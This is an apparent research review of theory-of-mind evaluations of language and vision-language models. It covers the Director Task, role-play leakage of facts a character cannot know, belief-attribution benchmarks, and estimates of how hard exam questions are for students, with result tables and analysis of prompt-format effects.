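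Gu and colleagues also reworded the judgement question, for example by asking whether it was "wrong" of Mary to pay, but the three models in the table never scored above 30%. None of the rewordings asked whether the action was reasonable given what Mary knew, so the models may have been judging by the facts of the story. The prompt about awareness comes closer to asking this, and with it judgement scores rose to between 78% and 87%. Without true-belief stories, it is unclear how much of the rise came from better reasoning about the character and how much from a greater readiness to treat people as uninformed.

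### Asking what a director can see

In SimpleToM, asking models about awareness before the main question improved their predictions. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a similar question made the models' choices worse. The experiment adapts the Director Task, a test for people that Boaz Keysar and colleagues published in 2000. Two people, a director and a participant, sit on opposite sides of a grid of slots, some of which are closed on the director's side. The director tells the participant which objects to move, and the procedure makes clear that only objects both can see are part of the game.

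Suppose the grid holds three candles and the smallest is in a slot the director cannot see into. When the director asks for "the small candle", the participant should take the smaller of the other two. Reaching for the smallest one is an egocentric error, because the participant has followed their own view. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, cite an experiment with a version of this task in which children aged about six reached for the wrong object 52% of the time and adults 24%.

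Guo and colleagues generated 160 images of a table with three or four numbered blocks. A director stands on the far side, facing the model, and a partition hides the largest block from the director. The researchers gave these images to vision-language models, which take images as well as text, told them that the director says "move the largest block", and asked "Which number will you move?" They count the largest block that the director can see as the correct answer.

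Each image came with two prompts, identical except that one first asked which blocks the director can see. The model answered this visibility question and chose a block in the same reply. If the question only measured what the model had inferred about the director's view, adding it would not change which block the model chose. Each model answered each prompt five times per image, which makes 800 replies. The table gives the percentage of replies in which the model chose the hidden block. The last column is for a third prompt, which kept the visibility question and added a statement about what the director knows.

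| Model | Without the visibility question | With it | With it and the added statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8 | 82.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3 | 78.3 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9 | 41.8 | 2.5 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | not tested |

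Asking the six GPT models which blocks the director could see raised their share of hidden-block choices by 12 to 88 percentage points, although they mostly answered the question correctly. The clearest case is GPT-5.6 Terra, which in about 83% of its replies left the hidden block off its list of what the director could see and then chose that block. Without the question, Terra chose correctly 91% of the time, so these errors don't show that it is unable to use what it knows about the director's view.

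Two models showed no effect. Grok 4.6 rarely chose the hidden block under either prompt. Muse Glimmer-30B chose it in a fifth of its replies and almost always listed it among the blocks the director could see, so its errors came from misjudging the director's view. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model in the study, answered only the version with the visibility question and chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

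### How the question changes the request

Guo and colleagues think that the visibility question changes how the model interprets the request. They compare this to a finding from survey research that people who have just answered a question about their relationship may leave it out when asked about their life as a whole, because they have already covered it. Similarly, once the model has answered a question about the director's view, it may take "Which number will you move?" to be about its own view, in which the hidden block is the largest.

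Several variations of the prompt support this explanation:

- When the second question was which block the director means, the visibility question raised hidden-block choices by at most 3.6 points. This question is explicitly about the director, so the model has little reason to switch to its own view.
- A question about the number of blocks on the table, in place of the visibility question, changed the GPT models' choices by at most 5.4 points. Having to answer an extra question therefore does not explain the effect.
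- Stating which blocks the director can see, instead of asking, raised hidden-block choices on only one of four models, GPT-6 Sol, by about 21 points.
- Asking which block the director wants the model to move lowered hidden-block choices on all six GPT models. For Terra they fell from 91% to 15%.

Qwen3.8-27B also returns the reasoning it writes before answering. After the visibility question, the model interpreted "the largest block" as the largest in its own view in 39% of its reasoning texts, compared with 12% without the question. It chose the hidden block in 334 replies after the question, and in 318 of these it acknowledged in its reasoning that the director could not see that block. A model's written reasoning isn't necessarily what produced its answer, but here it is consistent with the results of the other variations.

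Most of Qwen's choices are not leaks by this report's definition, because the model did not treat the director as knowing about the hidden block. It took the phrase to describe the scene as the model saw it. The request allows this interpretation, since people can refer to things they cannot currently see. Keysar's procedure rules out this interpretation by telling participants which objects are part of the game, but the basic prompt of Guo and colleagues explains only when the director can see a block.

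The added statement in the last column of the table removes the ambiguity by explaining that the director does not know about the blocks behind the partition, so the director's words refer only to visible blocks. With this statement, fewer than 1% of any model's replies listed the visible blocks correctly but chose the hidden one. In nearly all the remaining replies that chose the hidden block, the model also wrongly listed it as visible.

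The statement did not make the models accurate overall. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the correct block in only 53% of replies, because it often took "largest" to mean the block with the largest number painted on it. The statement also supplies the inference that the task is meant to test, so good behaviour under it is weak evidence that a model would make the inference unaided. The prompt without the visibility question provides better evidence, because it says nothing about what the director knows. With that prompt, five of the six GPT models chose the hidden block in fewer than 7% of replies.

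### An earlier design in which asking helped

Asking had the opposite effect in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that came out earlier the same year. They showed nine vision-language models 12 scenes with coloured blocks. In each scene, a partition hid one block from the director. A request such as "move the largest block" again fitted the hidden block from the model's side and another block from the director's. In separate prompts, each model said which blocks the director could see, chose a block to move, or did both in that order. The table shows how many scenes each model got right.

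| Model | Visible blocks | Move, asked alone | Move, after the visibility question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Correct moves rose from 12.0% to 59.3% when the visibility question came first. Gemini 3.0 Pro made 12 of the 13 correct moves without the question, so the other eight models rose from 1% to 54%. Four models made the correct move in at least eight more scenes, but GPT-5.4 still got every move wrong after listing the visible blocks in the same reply.

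Zhang and colleagues checked whether the models simply had trouble with sizes or instructions. They removed the partition, or moved the director to the model's side of the table, so that the largest block in the model's view was also the right one to move. Each of the seven models they tested then chose correctly in at least 11 of 12 scenes. This rules out an inability to find the largest block, but it doesn't show that the models can take the director's perspective, since a model that always follows its own view would also pass.

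Both experiments tested GPT-5.5. In the earlier one, its correct moves rose from 0 to 10 out of 12 when the visibility question came first. In the later one, its accuracy fell from 93% to 80%. Accuracy could not have fallen from 0 and had little room to rise from 93%, so the main thing to explain is why the same model performed so differently on the move question alone.

Guo and colleagues note that the two studies differ in their scenes, labels, answer format and wording, and that their data do not show which difference matters. The use of reasoning is another difference that could matter. Zhang and colleagues ran their models without chain of thought, so the models could work out the director's view before choosing only by answering the visibility question. The models in the later study reasoned before every reply. Even when not asked to, Qwen3.8-27B worked out what the director could see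 in 94% of its reasoning texts. The visibility question adds little information for a model that already does this, so it may mainly affect how the model reads the request. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by running the same prompts with reasoning on and off.

Small differences in wording could also contribute. In another Director Task study, *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy depended on whether the instruction used "from your point of view" or "from my point of view".

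### How far the challenge applies to SimpleToM

Guo and colleagues argue that a correct report paired with a wrong action proves little unless the experimenter also measures the action without asking for the report. They list SimpleToM and the study by Zhang and colleagues among the tests that ask for both in one prompt. But the main behaviour scores in SimpleToM come from prompts that contain no question about awareness, and the 12.0% in the earlier Director Task comes from a prompt that asks only for the move. Both studies therefore include this baseline, and a preceding question cannot have caused the poor scores.

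In SimpleToM, by contrast, the reminder raised behaviour scores by 30 to 33 points on the three models in the earlier table. The reminder includes both a question and its answer, so the result does not show which of them helped. A version of the story that simply said Mary did not know about the mould would separate their effects, as the statement about visible blocks does in the Director Task.

The Director Task is ambiguous because the model is part of the scene, with its own view of the table, and has to say what it will do itself. SimpleToM's behaviour question, "what will Mary probably do next?", is about a third person, and the model has no position in the supermarket that could give the question another meaning. The closest match in the Director Task is the question about which block the director means, where asking about visibility barely increased errors. The crowdworkers also confirmed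 that an unaware person would be unlikely to take the wrong action. The challenge therefore does little to weaken SimpleToM's results on behaviour. It is stronger for the judgement question, since "reasonable" can mean reasonable given the facts or given what Mary knew.

Image tasks can also require a spatial step that SimpleToM does not. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a toy monkey sits across from the camera, facing a card that reads "81". The model is expected to answer that the monkey sees the string upside down, as "18". The 24 models tested recognised that the monkey's view differed from their own 90.4% of the time, but gave the right string only 10.3% of the time. They were also close to chance at rotating strings when no monkey was involved. A model that cannot work out the other view may fall back on its own, which looks like a failure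 to apply what it knows about the monkey. In the story about the crisps, a model that has recognised Mary's ignorance only needs to know what shoppers normally do.

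## Speaking as a character who lacks the information

The tests so far ask a model questions about a person. In role-play, the model writes the person's words in free text. Zhang's role-play experiments, from an October 2026 preprint, measure how often models leak privileged knowledge when they do this.

### Twin scenes and net use

In one of his scenes, Mira Sen is a volunteer in an invented coastal district. The scene's record contains a remark by Alex, "The glove is in the church", and a field that marks it as inaudible to Mira. Her companion asks what information she got about the item and its location. Playing Mira, Qwen3.5-9B answered, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church", and added that he hadn't been speaking to her directly. In a separate request, the same model correctly answered that Mira had not heard the remark.

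There are 480 such scenes, each with a twin. In the twin of Mira's scene, Alex says the broom is in the stairwell. Net use is the share of replies that mention the scene's own fact minus the share that mention the twin's fact. If 70 of 100 replies to Mira's scene mention the glove or the church, and 3 mention the broom or the stairwell, net use is 70 − 3 = 67 percentage points.

A program counts mentions of objects and places from a fixed list of 12 each. Its results matched human labels on almost all of the 790 replies Zhang used to check it. The scenes are short, come from templates and contain one hidden fact each, so the rates may not hold for long stories with many characters.

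The prompt's wording also encourages leaks to some extent. It tells the model to reply using the character sheet and the scene, and the companion's question assumes that Mira received some information. A model could take this as permission to use everything in the record. However, several proprietary models answered such questions without leaking. If the open-weight models had only misunderstood the task, an explicit rule against leaking should have reduced their leak rate much more than it did.

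### Speech the character cannot understand or hear

The first of the preprint's three studies uses characters from one game series. The 11 open-weight models had a net use of 66.7 points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72.2 points for speech she could not hear. When Zhang counted only replies that named both the object and the place, the figures were 47.8 and 54.5 points, so the character passed on the complete fact in about half of all cases.

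Most models could tell from the list of a character's languages that she did not understand the speech, but the list had little effect on what she said. Adding it to her record changed net use by less than 5 points. A prose sentence about what she could not understand worked better, lowering net use to about 34 points. Worked examples in the prompt lowered it by about 40 points in the four models that Zhang tested with them.

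A general instruction to respect the character's knowledge roughly halved net use for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, to 23 points each, but Qwen3.5-9B stayed at about 84.

### Hidden actions, private messages and searches

In the second study, a character can also miss a fact by not seeing where someone puts an object, or because the fact is in a private message to someone else. Zhang first ran this study on all 11 open-weight models, then repeated it with four of them on 96 new scenes, with characters he had invented. The record has an explicit field for whether the character has access. The table gives net use in percentage points for the new scenes. The last column is the percentage of cases in which the model, when asked separately, correctly answered that the character had missed the event.

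| Model | Unheard speech | Unknown language | Hidden action | Private message | Access judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 5.5 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 22.4 | 100 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 87.2 | 71.1 | 66.4 | 52.6 | 99.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 99.0 | 66.4 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.4 | 51.3 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 100 |
| Average | 72.3 | 47.2 | 69.3 | 67.6 | |

A model that always said the character missed the event would score 100% in the last column, so Zhang also asked about events the character did perceive. Each of the four models was right about at least 93% of these. When he counted only the scenes in which a model had correctly judged that the character missed the event, net use was still 64 points.

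GLM-4.7-Flash is the most informative case because correcting its misjudgments about what characters understood was not enough to stop its leaks. In the first study, it answered that the character understood the speech in every foreign-language scene, which seemed to explain the leaks. When the record included an explicit field, it judged access correctly almost every time, yet its characters still used foreign speech at 71 points.

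The lower average for unknown languages comes partly from poor translation. Three of the four models translated the Japanese sentences correctly at most 75% of the time. Excluding the languages a model handled badly, the average was 51 points.

The leaks did not fade as the conversation went on. Zhang inserted two or four scripted exchanges between the event and the question, with the event still in the input. Net use for unheard speech was 69 points with no added exchanges and 71 with four. For unknown languages, it rose from 43 to 58.

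The hidden fact also influenced what characters did. The models chose which of two places a character would search, and the share of characters who searched a given place was 49 to 63 percentage points higher when the hidden fact named that place. If the choice didn't depend on the hidden fact, the share who searched the church would be the same whether Alex had put the glove there or in the stairwell. The models had correctly judged that the character had no access to the fact, but still chose the action of someone who knew it, as Gu and colleagues found with the predictions in SimpleToM.

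### Proprietary models and model size

Zhang also tested six proprietary models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on scenes from the first study. The first four result columns show net use, in percentage points, for different ways of stating the limit. The last column shows the percentage of replies that used the speech when the character had access to it.

| Model | Languages listed | Marked as not audible | Marked as not understood | Limit stated in prose | Use with access |
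|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 99.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 35.8 | 21.7 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 43.4 | 21.2 | 93.8 |

Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, although it judged the character's access correctly in 96.5% of cases. The proprietary models answered only the direct question about what was said. On that question, the open-weight models had a net use of 82 points for speech the character could not understand and 87 for speech she could not hear, so the gap between the two groups is larger than in the headline figures.

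All these results come from single runs, mostly with reasoning off or at the lowest setting the provider allows. They don't show how the models would behave with more reasoning, which could reduce leaks or, as happened with one open-weight model, make them more frequent.

Size alone does not explain which models leak. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far larger than any of the 11 open-weight models but leaks about as much as they do. Among those 11, Gemma-4-31B did much better than the smaller Gemma-4-12B on unheard speech in the second study's format, with a net use of 0 points versus 78. But Seed-OSS-36B, the largest of the 11 by parameter count, scored 60. Developers also train their models differently, so comparing models across companies cannot isolate the effect of size.

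Net use counts only facts that a reply names, so it misses any fact that influences the text without appearing in it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a short story without mentioning the word or hinting at it. None of the stories contained the word. A second model was then asked which of two stories had been written with a given secret. For stories by some models, it was right up to 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the secret "violin", described a slender stringed instrument.

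Short jokes did not give the secret away, and a character's reply in Zhang's scenes is also short, so there is probably little room for this kind of influence. The search test would detect any influence on the character's actions, but it was not run on the proprietary models. Their near-zero scores therefore show only that they don't repeat hidden facts, not that the facts have no effect on them.

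### How much the prompt's format matters

Gemma-4-31B hardly leaked unheard speech in the second study, but in the first study's format its net use for such speech was about 52 points. To find out why, Zhang took the hearing prompts from the second study and replaced one feature at a time with its counterpart from the first. He replaced the general instructions, the character sheet, the layout of the scene record or the question, and finally all four. These are some of the results for unheard speech, as net use in percentage points:

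| Model | Original prompt | Instructions | Character sheet | Scene layout | Question | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 62 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 10 | 68 | 19 | 9 | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 26 | 70 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | not tested | 0 | 0 | not tested | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 13 |

Changing the scene layout alone raised Gemma-4-31B's score from 0 to 62 points, although the record still marked the speech as inaudible. Qwen3.8-27B was sensitive to the character sheet instead. Both effects recurred in 96 other scenes, where the new layout raised Gemma-4-31B's score from 0 to 96 and the new character sheet raised Qwen3.8-27B's from 6 to 72. When the character could hear the speech, both models passed it on in at least 80% of replies under every version of the prompt, so the low scores were not due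 to silence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did not leak when only the character sheet or only the layout changed, but its leakage reached 21 points when all four features changed. Testing one change at a time would have missed this. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at zero with all four changes, and Claude Opus 5.5 rose to 1 point.

A leak rate therefore depends on the prompt format as well as the model. Gemma-4-31B appears to respect what a character can hear when tested with the second study's hearing prompts, but not when tested with the first study's layout. The format matters much less for models such as Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano, whose leak rates stayed above 85 points under every version.

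### Reasoning before the reply

In a third study, Zhang let seven open-weight models reason before they replied. Their net use of speech the character could not understand hardly changed, while their net use of unheard speech fell by 8.5 points on average. Almost all of that drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, which fell from 73 to 18 points. Qwen3.8-27B also passed on speech the character could hear in 100% of replies, up from 61%, so it had not simply become less likely to repeat speech.

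GLM-4.7-Flash got worse on speech the character could not understand, going from 63 to 89 points. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping in a language the character did not know, but it still had the character tell his companion where the wallet was.

### The conventions of fiction as an explanation

Zhang suggests that the leaks may come from the text models are trained on. Fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and mentions things that a character fails to notice. A model trained on many such texts would learn to continue a scene using information about the whole situation, and might do the same when speaking as one character.

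If so, a model that writes the character's line as the scene's author should leak about as much as one that role-plays her. Zhang compared these two versions, and also tried role-play with an added rule that the character knows only what she could perceive and understand. In a fourth version, the model describes the scene as a narrator. A narrator may mention anything, so this version shows only whether the model can find the fact and report it.

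| | Net use, not understood | Net use, not heard | Use with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 82 | 87 | 88% |
| Author | 76 | 81 | 84% |
| Narrator | 95 | 97 | 98% |
| Role-play with the added rule | about 62 | about 68 | about 79% |

Models leaked nearly as much when writing as the character's author as when role-playing the character. Part of the small difference may arise because, as authors, they also passed on slightly less of what the character did hear. The added rule also reduced this legitimate use, by 9 points, while reducing leaks by about 20.

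The author condition makes it less likely that models leak because the prompt addresses them as the character and they confuse her knowledge with their own. Models still leak when they write as authors and are not addressed as the character. But this result is weak evidence that fiction is the cause. A novelist writing Mira's dialogue also has to remember that she did not hear Alex, so a leak in the author condition is the same error. Anything that affects both conditions, such as a general tendency to answer a question with whatever relevant fact is in the input, would produce similar rates.

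Testing the explanation directly would require models trained on different amounts of fiction. Zhang did not train any models or examine any model's internal states. The explanation also doesn't account for the format results unless some layouts resemble fiction more than others.

An older experiment provides some indirect support. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, had GPT-3.5 and Mixtral simulate two strangers at a party trying to find out whether they had a mutual friend. Each stranger had a list of friends. When one model saw both lists and wrote the whole dialogue, the mutual friend's name first appeared 13% of the way through on average. When two models each played one stranger and saw only that stranger's list, it appeared 39% of the way through. Either stranger could have mentioned the mutual friend without seeing the other's list, but the earlier timing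 suggests that the single model used its knowledge of both lists to choose the name.

In another version, two models played the strangers but could also see each other's private information. They reached their goal about as often as the single scriptwriter did. This matches Zhang's result that what a model can see matters more than whether it writes as an author or speaks as a character, although this comparison measured task success, as judged by GPT-4.

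Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on scripted dialogues and had it play one stranger with only that stranger's list. The model copied the scriptwriter's strategy even though it lacked the information behind it. In one dialogue, it opened by asking about a friend called Chris, whom the other stranger did not know, and then moved on to another name. Training on text from an all-knowing writer can therefore teach models to talk as if they had information about the other person. Whether ordinary fiction has the same effect has not been tested.

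### Giving the model only what the character perceives

Zhang tried two ways of separating the character's view from the rest of the scene. In the list-first prompt, the model lists what the character can currently perceive and understand, then replies based on that list. This prompt cut net use by about 65% on average. Speech that reached the character through a translator still came up about as often as before.

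The method works only if the list contains no hidden facts. Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Seed-OSS-36B wrote such lists and then leaked almost nothing. When the character could not understand the speech, GLM-4.7-Flash leaked the hidden object or place into 91% of its lists and Qwen3.5-9B into 53%.

In the other method, the character view, software makes the decision instead of the model. It uses the access record to replace each event the character missed with whatever she could still observe. If she did not see where Alex put an object, the model reads only that he appears to put something away. Across all 11 open-weight models and the four types of missed event, average net use fell from 60.7 points to zero.

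That result is almost inevitable, because a model can't repeat a fact it never received. The more useful finding is that, with the character view, characters used accessible facts as often as before and still reported the observable part of an event, such as Alex putting something away, in every reply. When the software deleted missed events completely, characters reported that part in only 32% of replies.

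Asking the models to do the filtering themselves worked less well. It nearly eliminated leaks of foreign speech and private messages, but the models' use of content their characters could access fell by 29 and 41 points. Qwen3.8-27B reduced a Japanese remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character spoke Japanese.

The character view depends on an accurate record of who can perceive what. A game engine may already have this record, but for a novel it has to be built. In *Staying In Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model build one for characters from novels and checked it by hand.

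### Facts the model learned in training

Filtering the input can't remove what a model already knows. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this knowledge with 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. They asked about modern concepts that a historical character could not know, and about people or fictional figures from outside a character's world.

For each topic, the model answers two separate prompts in character. The first is a yes-or-no question about whether the character knows of the topic, and the answer should be no. The second is a factual question with four possible answers and an option to decline, which the model should take. The last column below gives the percentage of cases in which the model answered no to the first prompt but did not decline the second.

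| Model | Limit recognised | Declined to answer | Recognised, did not decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 37.5 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8 | 41.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 24.7 |

A model that answers when its character should decline may be guessing. To test this, Han and colleagues took the cases in which a model had recognised the limit of its character's knowledge but still chosen the correct answer about an outside figure. They then asked the model a related question while it played that figure, who would know the answer. GPT-5.5 was right in 510 of 519 cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 388, so these two models almost certainly had the knowledge. Qwen3-8B was right in only 51 of 101, which suggests that some of its answers were guesses.

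The test has no questions that the character ought to answer, so a model that always declined would get a perfect score. The failures are still real, and they include proprietary models, which mostly did not reveal hidden facts in Zhang's scenes. The two studies have no models in common, and multiple choice may make leaks more likely because it shows the model the correct answer. Zhang's scenes also state what the character cannot hear or understand, whereas in this test the model has to infer what someone from another century or another story would know.

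## Attributing knowledge and beliefs to users and learners

Users and learners, like characters in a story, may lack facts that a model learned in training. A user can hold a mistaken belief, and students often cannot answer exam questions that the model answers easily. A model can misread a belief that its user has stated, overestimate what people know, or fail to answer as a less-informed person would.

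### First-person and third-person beliefs

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. It puts 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false, into 13 question templates. Three kinds of question matter most here. In this example, p is the false statement that humans use only 10% of their brains:

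| Task | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a fact | I believe that p. Is it true that p? | No |
| First-person belief | I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | Yes |
| Third-person belief | Mary believes that p. Does Mary believe that p? | Yes |

The belief questions are much easier than a false-belief task because the text states the belief, so the model doesn't have to work out what anyone saw. The correct answer is "yes" whether p is true or false. If a model does worse when p is false, its own knowledge of p has affected its answer.

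Across the 15 models in the 2024 study, accuracy on false beliefs was 80.7% in the third person and 54.4% in the first person. A journal version followed in November 2025 with 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises how much less often the models acknowledged false beliefs than true ones, in per cent:

| | Models before GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-4o and later models |
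|---|---|---|
| First-person belief | 38.6 | 34.3 |
| Third-person belief | 15.5 | 1.6 |

The newer models also judged 91.5% of the false statements correctly when asked to check them, so they usually had the knowledge that could interfere.

James Zou, who led the study, concludes in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) that models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the user. He gives the example of telling ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT asks for more context and explains that the 10% figure is a myth. This reply fails to answer the question, but if anything, explaining the myth to Zou presupposes that he doesn't know the truth.

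### Is the model correcting the user?

The reply suggests that the model may instead recognise the user's belief but correct it rather than report it. Developers train models to give accurate information, so the model would be applying a learned habit to a question that doesn't call for it. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain similarly describes the error as a premature fact-check.

On the third-person questions, the newer models do almost equally well on Mary's true and false beliefs, so their trouble with the user's false beliefs isn't a general difficulty with reporting beliefs they know to be false. The correction explanation fits this result, because Mary isn't there to be corrected. However, a model that assumed only its user to be well informed would produce the same pattern. The older models also do worse on Mary's false beliefs than on her true ones, which a habit of correcting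 the user doesn't explain unless they also apply it to absent people.

The text models write before answering provides more direct evidence. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, repeated the first-person task with ten open-weight models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. In one item, the user says they suppose that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, then asks whether they suppose this. Gemma 3 12B wrote that the question was whether the statement is true. It corrected the pope to Urban II and Buddhist rule to Muslim rule, then answered "no".

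Nguyen and Salim had another model sort 9,000 such chains of thought by their main strategy. In 42.9% of them, the model checked the claim. When the claim was false, these chains led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. The chains without a fact-check did about equally well on true and false claims, so the truth of a claim seems to matter mainly when the model checks it. The categories did not distinguish between a model that corrects the user and one that reasons that the user must know better, so this result alone doesn't rule out a leak.

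They also added a reminder that the model's job was to answer the question about the user's stated belief and not to check facts. These are the percentages of correct answers for "I believe that":

| Model | True claims | False claims | False claims, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 25 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 79 | 97 |
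| Gemma 3 12B | 99 | 91 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85 | 28 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |

The reminder gives no information about the user, yet it almost tripled the score of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B. If the model had misjudged what its user believes, it would have had little reason to change its answer so often. Averaged over the models and four expressions such as "I believe" and "I think", the reminder raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, while an instruction to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. Nguyen and Salim call the problem task confusion, meaning that the model answers whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it.

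The correct answer in this test is always "yes", so a model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score, and the reminder might partly just make models more agreeable. Nguyen and Salim varied the position of "yes" among the options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for saying yes. They suggest adding questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?" in future work.

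The wording of the belief also matters. The gap between true and false claims was 50 percentage points for "I vaguely remember" and 28 for "I believe". Part of the larger gap may come from the meaning of "remember", since strictly speaking nobody can remember something that never happened. For "I seriously doubt", the models did 14 points worse on true claims than on false ones. A user who doubts a true claim is mistaken, so a model that corrects mistakes should do worse on true claims. A model that assumes its user knows the facts should too, so the reversal fits both explanations.

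Some indirect evidence suggests that training contributes. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) compares base models with versions trained to follow instructions. When a user expressed a belief and then asked a factual question, the instruction-trained models tended to rely less on the user's belief. This is consistent with a learned preference for the facts, but the comparison tested the models' factual answers, not their ability to report what the user believes.

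Most of the first-person errors in the models that Nguyen and Salim tested are better explained as corrections than as leaks, because a model that corrects the user isn't attributing its own knowledge to them. The errors still matter to someone who wants an assistant to take notes or keep track of what they have said. The study did not include proprietary models or third-person questions, so it doesn't show whether the same explanation holds for all the models in the journal version.

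### How hard a question is for other people

KaBLE tells the model what someone believes, but a teacher or examiner usually has to estimate what people know. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can make such estimates, using 4,183 questions from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge tests of English reading, and the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The difficulty of each question had already been measured on real test-takers, including more than 300 medical students for every medical question.

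Each of 21 models read a question, its options and the correct answer, then estimated its difficulty. Li and colleagues compared the estimates with the real difficulties using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the questions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. These are some of the results:

| Model | Medicine | English reading | SAT verbal | SAT maths | Average |
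|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| All 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

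GPT-5 ranked the medical questions best but did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo on SAT maths, so being able to solve the questions doesn't guarantee good estimates.

The evidence that the models overestimate people is that their difficulty estimates clustered towards the easy end of the scale, while the real difficulties were spread widely. A low correlation between estimated and real difficulty doesn't show overestimation, because random estimates would also have a correlation near zero, and a model that rated every question too easy by the same amount could have a perfect one. The clustering is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models had no example questions to show them how the scale corresponds to real students' results, so some of the low ratings could come from misunderstanding the scale.

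Li and colleagues attribute the poor estimates to a curse of knowledge. Of the medical questions that people found hardest, 70.4% were ones that more than 90% of the models answered correctly. To measure how hard each question was for the models, they treated the 21 models as a class of students and fitted a Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

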